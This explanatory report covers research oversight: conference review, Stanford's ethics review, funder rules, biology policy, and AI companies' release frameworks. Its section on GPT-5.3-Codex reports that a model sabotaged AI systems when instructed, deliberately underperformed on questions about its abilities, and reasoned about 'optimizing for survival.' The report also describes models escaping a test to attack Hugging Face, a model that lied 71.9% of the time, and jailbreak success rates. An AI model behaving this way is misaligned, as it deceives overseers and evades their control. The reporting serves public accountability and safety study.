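Black Hat describes the more than 100 Briefings, or research talks, at its August 2026 event as "peer-reviewed" and lists over 120 sponsored sessions separately. A board of security practitioners reviews the Briefings, and its members divide the subjects among themselves. In *Blackhat and Human Factors*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, one member describes being responsible for the track on how people's decisions affect security, which now also invites "interesting" uses of generative AI.

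Would-be speakers submit proposals through an online portal. Black Hat's *SecTor 2025 CFP Preparation Doc*, written for a sister event in Toronto, refers them to a page on coordinated disclosure before they begin. So Black Hat expects speakers to know about disclosure, but it is unclear whether the board checks that they have warned the affected company or would reject a good talk because others might misuse it.

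The conference schedule at least leaves time to fix a flaw before it is presented. Proposals for Black Hat Europe 2026 were due on July 22 for talks on December 9 and 10, so a speaker who reported a flaw to the product's maker on the day of the deadline would have given the maker 20 weeks.

At DEF CON, a volunteer board picks the main-stage talks from proposals, and separately run "villages" choose their own speakers. It is even less clear than at Black Hat how far any of them check for harm or disclosure. In August 2008, Boston's transit authority sued three MIT students who were about to present flaws in its fare cards at the conference, and a federal judge ordered them not to speak. Attendees already had the slides by then, and the court lifted the order ten days later.

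A talk at an academic conference normally presents a paper the conference has accepted. The reviewers could read up to 13 pages of method and results, often with the code, question the authors, and reject the work on ethical grounds. A board that selects talks from proposals has less information. But academic review does not control what researchers say elsewhere. USENIX lets authors give talks, post preprints and announce vulnerabilities publicly while their paper is under review, so an audience may see an attack months before an ethics committee reads about it.

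## Stanford's Ethics and Society Review and other funder requirements

A funder sees a project before the researchers have hired anyone or collected any data, while conference reviewers usually see it after the experiments are over. The funder can also withhold money the researchers need. Since 2020, Stanford University has withheld certain internal grants until applicants go through its Ethics and Society Review (ESR), which is meant to make AI researchers think about how their projects could harm society.

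The idea for the Ethics and Society Review came from a rejected grant application. Debra Satz, a philosopher and dean at Stanford, wrote in an email about the application that ethics boards deal with risks to human subjects rather than to human society. Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist on the same application, tells the story in the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*.

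Under the Common Rule, review boards should not consider the long-range effects of research findings. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, add that Stanford's board does not count a study of an algorithm as research on people, so most AI research there never reaches the board. They found the existing alternatives too weak because checklists and drop-in advice reach only the researchers who choose to use them, and conferences ask about ethics too late. A grant program could require every applicant to go through an early ethics review.

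### How the Stanford review works

The ESR began with the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which awards a few large grants to teams of professors and many small "seed" grants. In the first year the process went as follows:

1. Applicants added a statement of a page or more to their proposal. They described the project's main risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They then set out principles that anyone in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and explained how their own design applied them.
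2. HAI judged the proposals on merit and passed on only the ones it wanted to fund.
3. At least two professors on the ESR panel read each proposal, one from a related field and one from a different one. They wrote comments and rated their concern from 1 to 5, a score the applicants never saw.
4. The panel met to discuss the proposals that worried it most. It cleared some projects and asked the other applicants to respond.
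5. Those applicants replied by email or in a meeting, sometimes over several rounds.
6. The panel sent HAI its recommendation, and HAI released the money.

The organizers added the part about principles because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

One of the large grants was for AI tutors. The panel asked whose data the system would learn from, whether schools might use it to replace teachers, and whether a program rewarded for keeping students enrolled would neglect those most likely to drop out. The panel cleared the project after the researchers committed to designing for classrooms with a teacher present, testing the system with diverse groups of students, and consulting experts on educational equity throughout.

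HAI kept the final decision on each grant, so the panel is formally only advisory. But researchers must finish the process to receive funding, and they cannot disregard the panel's questions the way the Zurich team disregarded much of its committee's advice.

### What changed in the first year

The panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for seed grants. It asked all six large-grant teams and ten of the seed-grant teams to respond, or 39% of the total. It eventually supported every project.

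Panelists raised a new ethical issue on 26 of the 35 seed proposals. They most often pointed to possible harm to particular groups, while applicants had written most about whether their data and participants were representative. Fourteen of the 35 statements discussed matters such as participants' consent, which an ethics board should handle anyway.

In a survey of seed-grant researchers, 58% of those who answered said the ESR had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. The interviews suggest a smaller effect. Only four of 16 researchers could name a concrete change they had made, though one team was considering making privacy its main research question. Six expected the review to shape their work later, and five saw no effect on their design. The remaining researcher might have changed something if the review had come before the team collected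 the data that concerned the panel.

Several limitations make these figures slightly less reliable. The people who built the scheme also published the evaluation, although outsiders conducted the interviews. The evaluation included no record of what researchers thought beforehand, about a third of the seed projects did not answer the survey, and a few applicants had chosen the program because of the ESR.

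Some of the commitments were also weak. One team wanted to develop a noninvasive way to measure stress at work. It recognized that oppressive employers could misuse the technology, but at first promised only to take privacy seriously. When the panel asked for specific design features, the team explained how it would protect its own data but not what would happen once a company sold the product. The panel settled for a promise to explain the importance of the privacy features in every paper, which places no obligation on employers who buy the sensor.

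### How far the scheme has spread

By November 2024 the ESR had reviewed over 160 proposals from more than 250 researchers, covering over $67 million in AI research funds, according to a letter from Stanford HAI (2024) to the US National Science Foundation. Panels found a risk of bias in 80% of HAI projects and a risk of deliberate misuse in 61%.

The letter describes a team that wanted to predict which new chemicals would be toxic. While filling in the ESR template, the researchers realized that someone could use the tool to find poisons. They offered to publicize its proper uses and monitor who used it, but the panel wanted more. The team consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, concluded that existing guidance was inadequate, and returned to the ESR for help. The ESR then began to develop its own framework for misuse of AI in biomedicine. This result is better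 than most from the first year because the researchers found the danger themselves before building the tool.

The requirement is still in force. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* call, which offers about 25 grants of up to $75,000, requires a one-page ESR statement and lists the panel's recommendation among the selection criteria.

It is less clear how far the scheme has spread outside HAI. Stanford University (2023) reported that other programs and schools on campus were exploring it and that several major technology companies, which it did not name, were using it as a model. The Stanford Daily reports that researchers have also asked the panel for reviews that no grant required. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation has paid for some of the expansion, according to CASBS, the Stanford research center that helps run the ESR.

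### Horizon Europe's ethics appraisal

The European Union applies a similar idea on a far larger scale. Horizon Europe, its main research program for 2021–2027, requires every applicant to fill in a table of yes-or-no questions on nine areas, from human embryos to AI. Anyone who answers "yes" to a question must also write a self-assessment explaining the issue and how the project will deal with it.

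The European Commission's *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021), still the current guide, sets these AI questions for Horizon Europe:

- Does the project develop, deploy or use AI?
- Could the system stigmatize people or discriminate against them?
- Does it interact with, replace or influence human decision-making?
- Could it harm society or the environment, either as intended or through "plausible alternative uses"?
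- Does it raise any other ethical issue, such as covert or addictive AI?

The question about alternative uses covers distant harms that an American ethics board should not weigh. In serious cases, applicants may have to supply an impact assessment that includes the period after deployment.

Two ethics experts then screen each shortlisted proposal that raises ethical issues, according to the European Commission's *Ethics in Horizon Europe* (2022). Proposals involving human embryos skip this step and go straight to a full assessment by at least four outside experts. Other proposals get a full assessment if the screeners find serious or complex issues. The assessors can clear the project, ask for more information or add requirements to the grant agreement.

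Like Stanford, the EU refuses a proposal on ethics grounds only as a last resort. In *Ethics Appraisal Procedure*, the Commission official Fernandez-Ranada (2026) explains that a proposal can be declared ethically unacceptable only in a second assessment, and that this happens in exceptional cases. The University of Ljubljana's *Guide on Ethics Appraisal Procedure in Horizon Europe* (2026) states that the EU cannot then finance the project.

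These rules would have applied to the earlier cases if Horizon Europe had funded them. Fernandez-Ranada's examples of serious or complex issues include deception that may harm participants, which describes the Reddit experiment, and intrusive data processing such as web-crawling, which could describe LAION-5B. The slides also define participants as anyone the research observes or may influence in any way, which is much broader than the Common Rule's definition.

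Two sets of reviewers assess potential misuse. A separate security screening covers knowledge that criminals or terrorists could adapt and anything that might lead to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Ethics experts review other kinds of misuse, such as surveillance technology that could curtail civil liberties. This division makes sense given the reviewers' expertise, but some AI systems raise both kinds of concern.

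### Funders that mostly ask for a statement

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, and the US National Science Foundation (NSF) have asked applicants to describe the effects of their work on society. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) argues that such requirements give applicants little reason to mention harms, because the wording is about public benefit and the needs of society.

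The same paper describes a British trial in which nanoscientists applying to the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, now part of UKRI, had to submit a register of their project's risks. Most wrote about relatively minor risks, such as laboratory safety. Very few considered the environment, and none considered future effects on society. Applicants to the ESR wrote about society far more often, perhaps because they were asked about it directly and a panel was going to respond.

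In the United States, Section 10343 of the CHIPS and Science Act, passed in August 2022, gave the NSF 24 months to revise its instructions so that proposals include ethical and societal considerations where these apply. Applicants may describe readily foreseeable risks and how they would reduce them, or state that they see none. The NSF's director must evaluate these statements and factor them into award decisions "as deemed necessary".

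The deadline passed on August 9, 2024. Later that month, the NSF requested public comment on how to carry out the law, and it has since archived the request. In its response, Stanford suggested adding possible harms to the "broader impacts" statement that the NSF already requires, and recruiting one or two extra reviewers to read the statement.

The NSF does not seem to have started requiring a statement of societal risks. It postponed a new edition of its proposal guide, so the 2024 edition still applies, with supplements, according to Health Research, Inc.'s *NSF Policy Notice* (2026). In July 2026 it published a draft overhaul. *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG* (Cobb, 2026), written for a federation of biology societies, lists the main changes, which do not include such a statement. The draft would, however, let the NSF cut or end a grant because of "changes in priorities". The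 NSF could also use that power to stop a project that had become dangerous, but this would require someone to check funded projects for danger.

Private funders can set their own terms and reject a project for any reason. Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, and the Long-Term Future Fund both support AI safety research, some of which involves building misbehaving models to study them. Neither appears to publish an ethics-review requirement like Stanford's. Their staff may well consider a project's dangers, but outsiders cannot tell what standard they apply.

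| Funder | What applicants provide | Can an ethics review hold up the money? |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | A page on risks to society and how to reduce them | Yes, until the review is complete; HAI makes the final decision |
| Horizon Europe | Yes-or-no answers, and a self-assessment if any answer is "yes" | Yes, and a second assessment can rule out funding |
| UKRI (as of 2021) | A statement of impact, mostly about benefits | No separate ethics review of societal risks |
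| NSF | A statement of broader impacts, mostly about benefits | The 2022 law would let risks affect awards, but the NSF seems not to have applied it |
| Coefficient Giving, Long-Term Future Fund | No published equivalent | They can refuse any proposal, at their own discretion |

### US rules on dual-use biology

Stanford and Horizon Europe ask applicants what could go wrong. US funding policy on dual-use biology research, whose results could do serious harm as well as good, instead lists particular hazards and bars federal funding for research that creates them.

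In 2024 the U.S. government combined its separate rules on dual-use research and on enhanced pathogens. The combined policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, and universities had prepared for it. On May 5, President Donald Trump signed an executive order requiring the White House science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also suspended federally funded work that might count as dangerous.

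The replacement came more than ten months late. The United States Government's *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20, 2026, covers federally funded research under these headings:

- **Dangerous gain-of-function research** gets no federal money. This is work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven ways, for example by making it more harmful, easier to spread or harder to treat, and that could have serious consequences for society.
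- **Potential gain-of-function research** could have such a result. It may go ahead only after a new federal review body has considered it.
- **Research abroad** gets no money if it involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns. Other risky work, in a country with inadequate oversight, needs an assessment of the threat and of whether the institution doing the work can oversee it adequately.

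Unlike earlier rules, which applied to a list of agents, this one applies to any agent if the risk is high enough. Researchers must state in writing whether their proposal falls under the first two headings, and an official at their institution certifies the application. If the work might be dangerous, a local committee of at least five experts helps assess its risks and benefits. The assessment covers harm to public health, agriculture, the economy and national security, including harm from the spread of dangerous information. Each year, the federal body may audit up to a quarter of the statements that a proposal does not fall under those headings. Violators can lose their grants and be barred from federal life-science funding for up to five years.

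Universities have until January 16, 2027, to set up their committees, and the 2025 suspension continues until the agencies have issued guidance and the reviews are in place. A critic quoted by Infection Control Today (2026) argued that existing safeguards already support safe science, and asked what gap another committee would fill and who would choose its members.

### Biological AI models

The clearest gap is in computing, and the new policy leaves most of it open. Biological AI models learn from data such as DNA or protein sequences, and some can design new molecules. Suppose a university team with a federal grant trains such a model, uses it to design a more dangerous version of a virus, and plans to make that version in a laboratory.

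The policy allows the first step. Its definition of life-sciences research includes bioinformatics, so the team would have to say in its proposal whether the work was dangerous. But "purely computational" research is allowed unless it involves someone on the list of concerns. This category expressly includes using software to design new biological agents, so the second step is also allowed. The prohibition applies once the proposal includes a plan to make the agent. By then the design exists, and the policy has no rule on whether the team may release the model that produced it.

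One case for starting oversight at the laboratory is that a design on a computer cannot infect anyone, many designs would fail if built, and the same models help scientists develop drugs and vaccines. But someone outside the federal system can download a model and do the laboratory work elsewhere. The White House science office will convene a group to monitor AI in biology, and Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy does not call for a ban on using AI in hazardous projects.

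Few developers fill the gap themselves. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI development, counted how many biological models come with a documented safeguard, such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data or refusing certain requests. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* gives these figures:

| Models | Share with a documented safeguard |
|---|---|
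| All biological AI models | 3.2% |
| Frontier language models (the most capable general-purpose ones) | 95% |
| Biological models that are not language models | 1.4% |

Models outside the 3.2% are not necessarily dangerous. Many do things that would be of little use to an attacker, and some may have undocumented safeguards. Epoch AI's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, discussing an earlier count, noted that the most capable models tended to have more safeguards.

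Still, some models with dangerous abilities are openly available. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study that rated 23% of the highest-performing biological tools as having high potential for misuse, and found that 61.5% of those were fully open source. That is about one in seven of the highest-performing tools. A funder could make a safety check before release a condition of the grant, but the July 2026 policy does not.

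### Objections to review by funders

Researchers already complain about paperwork, and review by funders adds to it. One engineer in the first year of Stanford's review said that the later rounds felt "a little bit like busy work" and much like dealing with an ethics board. None of the researchers interviewed wanted a shorter statement, but nearly all said they would not have time for a more demanding process. Another engineer described a team that spent two hours thinking up bad uses of its own technology because it did not want to be embarrassed in front of the panel. If that reaction is common, writing a one-page statement is worth the effort when an informed person will read it.

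Panels may lack the expertise to judge what they read. Stanford's panel asked a team studying sea levels how it would share its findings with nearby Indigenous communities. The team replied that sea level does not change more for communities near an ice sheet than for others, and the panel dropped the question. That mistake did little harm, but a panel without the right expertise could also miss a real danger. Some researchers also said they couldn't tell from the panel's comments which concerns were serious.

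Funders can bring in specialists. According to the Commission official Karatzas (2022), scientific evaluators in Horizon Europe judge whether a proposed AI system is accurate, reliable and resistant to attack, and the ethics experts take that assessment into account. The new US review body for biology must include experts in fields from microbiology to cybersecurity and ethics. The policy does not list AI among these fields, though the body may add others.

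Commitments made to get a grant also mean little if nobody checks them afterwards. Bernstein and colleagues planned to have researchers report each year on how their projects had changed. In its 2026 call, HAI asks for a final report on findings, impact, future plans and publications, but does not mention the commitments a team made to the panel. Horizon Europe is stricter, because the self-assessment becomes part of the grant agreement and the Commission can check, review or audit a project while it runs. Under the US biology policy, researchers whose work turns out to be dangerous must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

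The academic freedom objection is harder to settle. Some Stanford engineers feared that a panel with the power to reject proposals would block important questions because of what might happen later, and one argued that ethical worries about a result make it more important to study. At least one panelist had wanted to veto several projects. Bernstein and colleagues reply that researchers can still seek money elsewhere, but admit the issue would need more thought if many funders adopted such reviews. Being able to go elsewhere protects researchers, but it also lets a team that dislikes the panel's questions avoid them by taking the same project to a funder without an ethics review.

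### Research that needs no grant

A company that pays for research out of its own revenue doesn't write a funding proposal, so no outside panel reads about the project before it begins. The Stanford scheme covers only Stanford researchers, and Horizon Europe reviews only the projects that apply to it.

The US biology policy reaches slightly further. A company that takes federal life-science money must check all its life-science research, including research it funds itself, and report annually any dangerous or potentially dangerous work. A company that takes none is only "strongly encouraged" to set up similar checks, though the government warns that failing to do so may affect its chances of federal grants and contracts. The government says it will explore rules or legislation for privately funded work. Even with such rules or laws, a company could still train biological models under the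 current exception for purely computational research.

Frontier language models have by far the most safeguards in Epoch AI's figures, even though they come mainly from companies that need no research grants. Those companies decide for themselves what to test and when a model is safe enough to release, which makes the case for relying on funders less straightforward.

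## The release of GPT-5.3-Codex and company release committees

Most leading AI companies use a safety framework to decide whether to launch a model. The framework lists the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards required for each, and some form of release committee applies it. In February 2026 a watchdog accused OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, of launching a model without safeguards that its own framework required, and much of the dispute was about one row of a table.

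### The accusation

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on February 5, 2026. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a High model removes existing bottlenecks to cyberattacks, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target.

OpenAI was not certain that the model could do this. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, explains that the company could not rule the capability out because GPT-5.3-Codex had passed the thresholds on all three of its cybersecurity tests. In the most realistic test, a series of attacks on simulated networks, the model succeeded in 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with eight for the previous Codex model.

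The High rating required OpenAI to protect the model from theft, put safeguards against misuse by outsiders in place before the launch, contribute to better cyberdefense, and have safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend, for instance by deceiving them or sabotaging their work. OpenAI's staff were already using GPT-5.3-Codex.

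The Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, said OpenAI had launched GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards. The charge raised a legal question because a California law, SB 53, had just begun to require large AI companies to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

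OpenAI had an automated safeguard that checked how staff used the model, but only after the fact, and OpenAI conceded that this would not be adequate for a formal report on the risks of internal use. It claimed that the framework's standard for misalignment safeguards did not apply, rather than that it had met the standard.

### Two readings of one row

OpenAI based its reading on the table's risk column. The column describes the danger that a model could get past the company's technical controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI argued that the misalignment safeguards exist to counter this danger, so a model needs them only if it has both abilities. The company said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy.

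The critics relied on the next column, which lists the required safeguards without that condition. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording did not look ambiguous. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* presents the Midas Project's side and cites the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, who reached the same conclusion.

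Another table in the framework gives the critics weaker support. Its entry on long-range autonomy requires a report on misalignment safeguards "if a model has High or Critical capabilities" in any of the areas OpenAI tracks. That could mean every High model, or only those with long-range autonomy, since the entry is about how to respond to that ability.

The critics have the better case on the rule's wording. It lists misalignment safeguards among the requirements for models rated High in cybersecurity, with no exception, and OpenAI admitted that the text could give the impression that they are always required. OpenAI's account of the rule's purpose is plausible, but it published that account on launch day, in a note saying it had "recently" noticed the problem. It could have rewritten the rule before the launch or followed the stricter reading until it had.

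There was a way to satisfy even the stricter reading. An appendix to the framework allows OpenAI to meet the misalignment requirement by showing, through evaluations of long-range autonomy, that a model cannot act on its own. But OpenAI had no robust evaluations of this kind. It relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a test of work at a computer's command line, and on its experts' judgment. The other evidence in the system card was mixed:

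- Irregular, a security company that tested the model, found that it solved none of the challenges in a benchmark of multi-stage attacks.
- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) saw it make progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks even after tens of hours.
- OpenAI thought the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".

OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex was High in cybersecurity, so it assumed that it was. It also had no reliable way to rule out long-range autonomy, but it assumed the model lacked it. Applying the same caution to autonomy would have triggered the misalignment safeguards, even on OpenAI's own reading.

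### No ruling so far

No court or regulator appears to have decided who was right. In February the California attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. The state sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, but that case centers on an incident in July, when OpenAI models escaped from a test and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants binding court orders and $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation of the unfair-competition law. A court could decide the case without ruling on what the framework required in February.

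The July incident made OpenAI's defense harder to use for later models. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, argued that a model that hacks another company over several days "clearly has long-range autonomy", and asked where the safeguards were. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...* that OpenAI did not answer specific questions about the models' risk level. But the models in that incident were newer and more capable, so their behavior does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability five months earlier.

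On May 28, 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and named it as the one that SB 53 requires, in place of the older Preparedness Framework. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

The new document repeats the High threshold for cybersecurity almost word for word, as "Tier 2", but leaves out the accompanying list of safeguards. Instead, OpenAI promises "appropriate" measures and says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels. The document covers internal use, but only "in some cases". If OpenAI launched a similar model today, the Midas Project would find it harder to show that the company had broken its legally required framework, though SB 53 also bans misleading statements about compliance.

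### How OpenAI decides on a launch

The Preparedness Framework sets out the following steps:

1. Staff run automated tests on the model and put the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, judges whether the model has crossed a High or Critical threshold. It can ask for deeper tests, such as attempts by human experts to get dangerous help from the model.
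3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. They describe how severe harm could come about, which safeguards would prevent it, how well those work and what risk remains.
4. The group recommends a launch, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards insufficient and proposes alternatives.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision.
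6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.
7. OpenAI publishes the test results and its reasoning, usually in a system card, but may redact them to protect safety or its intellectual property.

The Safety Advisory Group only advises management, which can overrule it or decide without it. The framework states that the group cannot "filibuster". Only the board has binding power over management. When OpenAI made the Safety and Security Committee an independent board committee, its members were a machine-learning professor, the head of another technology company, a retired general and a former corporate lawyer. They depend on management for briefings on major launches. OpenAI does not seem to have disclosed any case in which the board reversed a launch.

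The process does have strengths that other reviews lack. It covers research that involves no human subjects and needs no grant, and it takes place while someone can still stop the release. The committee also sees test results that the company keeps from the public, whereas an ethics board reads only a plan.

The framework covers a narrow range of harms, though its limits differ from an ethics board's. It deals with "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework because it did not fit the definition of severe harm, and now handles it through product rules and monitoring. So the framework would not require the Safety Advisory Group to consider whether a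 model could do what the Zurich researchers' bots did on Reddit. OpenAI's newer governance framework lists harmful manipulation as a risk, but describes the company's approach to it as "exploratory".

### The rewrite after August 2026

The Preparedness Framework has a level above High, called Critical. A Critical model could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI must halt development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. This is the framework's strictest rule, and it applies whether or not the company plans a launch. However, OpenAI both rates the model and specifies the safeguards.

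The rule soon became relevant. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that its next model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity. It had paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. Some work on Astra continued under stricter security. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first.

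OpenAI also promised in August to extend the framework to cover training as well as deployment. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company had concluded that the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. It has published parts of a new approach since then:

- On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to document their safety measures before they continue any advanced training run based on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It said it was still writing a framework to codify this.
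- On November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

No complete replacement for the April 2025 text seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so that text still provides the thresholds and decision rules. If OpenAI adopts the September proposal, its staff will have to make a case for safety before training continues, while the model is still easy to change. The proposal would not by itself give anyone outside the company the power to reject that case.

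### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the 2025 version, after staff had reported on a model's capabilities and safeguards, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether to release it. Before going ahead, they informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that chooses some of the company's directors.

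Anthropic's policy used to commit the company to pause if it could not provide the safeguards a model needed. Gallagher reports that version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped that commitment. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic had also written a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the main policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them. Since May, OpenAI has also used two documents, a voluntary one with detailed promises and a vaguer one that the law requires.

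Google DeepMind's 2025 framework assigned approval to internal governance bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council. It also commits the company to new tests when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On February 12, 2026, Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for hard problems. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

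When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google replied that Deep Think ran on the older model and that the existing evaluations applied. It later added that it had done further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. Google may have tested the model thoroughly in private, but nobody outside the company could check that during the week before the release.

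In its framework, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week after publishing the rule, it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, arguing that the limit did not apply to coding models. This is the clearest of the three breaches because the limit was a number and the company had measured the model against it.

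Meta and Microsoft have frameworks too. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares the frameworks of 12 companies and finds that they all include thresholds for dangerous capabilities, protection of the model against theft, and conditions for deployment. OpenAI says that Meta's framework partly inspired its own criteria for deciding which risks to track. The shared structure of these frameworks makes them easier to compare, but in the cases at OpenAI, Google and xAI, the question was whether a rule applied to a particular model, and each company decided that for itself.

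### Staff, outside testers and rivals

An American ethics board must include an outsider, but OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does not have to. Management appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes the group's final decisions. The members know the models far better than an outsider would, but they review their employer's product for the executive who appointed them. Any employee can report a suspected breach of the framework, and staff can ask for a summary of the group's recommendations.

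OpenAI says that since GPT-4 it has supported independent evaluations of its models before launch. But under the framework, it commits to outside testing only if the company judges that a launch warrants it and testers are available. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI gave early access to outside testers at Irregular, CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models.

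Apollo's findings bore directly on the misalignment dispute. When Apollo told the model to sabotage other AI systems in a simple simulated setting, it did so better than human experts and any earlier model Apollo had tested. Apollo rarely saw the model deceive anyone unprompted, but it sometimes deliberately did badly on questions about its abilities, and its reasoning mentioned "optimizing for survival" by avoiding limits on its deployment. OpenAI's argument about long-range autonomy was based mainly on what the model could not do, and Apollo warned that such gains in ability may weaken safety arguments of that kind.

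Tests of the safeguards against misuse also found weaknesses. OpenAI's testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that reliably get forbidden help with many kinds of requests, and found six complete and 14 partial ones. The UK institute built another in about 10 hours. With up to 200 tries per request, it obtained forbidden answers to 77.8% of the requests in a test set.

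OpenAI judged that the jailbreaks its own testers found were "not blocking", because users who got past one safeguard would still face others, such as monitoring and account bans. This judgment may well have been reasonable, since the tests focused on a single layer of protection. But the testers had no vote on whether the jailbreaks were serious enough to delay the launch.

Newer arrangements give outsiders more access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies let METR test their most capable internal models and shared private information about how they monitored them. METR could publish only the private information that the companies approved. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI began a pilot that places assessors from Apollo, METR and two other organizations inside the company. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover disputes, conflicts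 of interest and publication. These assessors should learn much more than a tester who gets a nearly finished model shortly before launch, but their access still depends on OpenAI's consent.

But competition puts pressure on companies to be less cautious. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because finding such capabilities could force a costly slowdown while rivals kept building. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments as a result. OpenAI's framework explicitly allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival.

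The evidence on how companies respond to this pressure is more mixed than the Midas Project suggests. OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High without proof, although a lower rating would have been more convenient. In August it accepted expensive delays, but by then one of its tests had caused an attack on another company. The February dispute was over a safeguard for internal use, which would have affected how OpenAI's staff worked but would never have been noticeable to customers.

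### What the state laws add

SB 53, in force since January 2026, turned some voluntary promises into legal duties. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to a summary by the website TensorFeed. A large developer has to:

- publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and follow it;
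- publish a report on each new model before deploying it, with a summary of its risk assessment and of any outside testing;
- report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services;
- protect employees who raise concerns.

A catastrophic risk is one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a much lower threshold than the one in OpenAI's own definition of severe harm.

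The law also covers some of what happens before a release. A large developer's framework must address catastrophic risks from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of those risks, normally every three months. Ethics boards and conferences learn less than this about a company's internal work. But the summaries are confidential, and the developer does not need the state's approval to continue the work.

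New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Like California's law, it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, but it gives them 72 hours to report a critical incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

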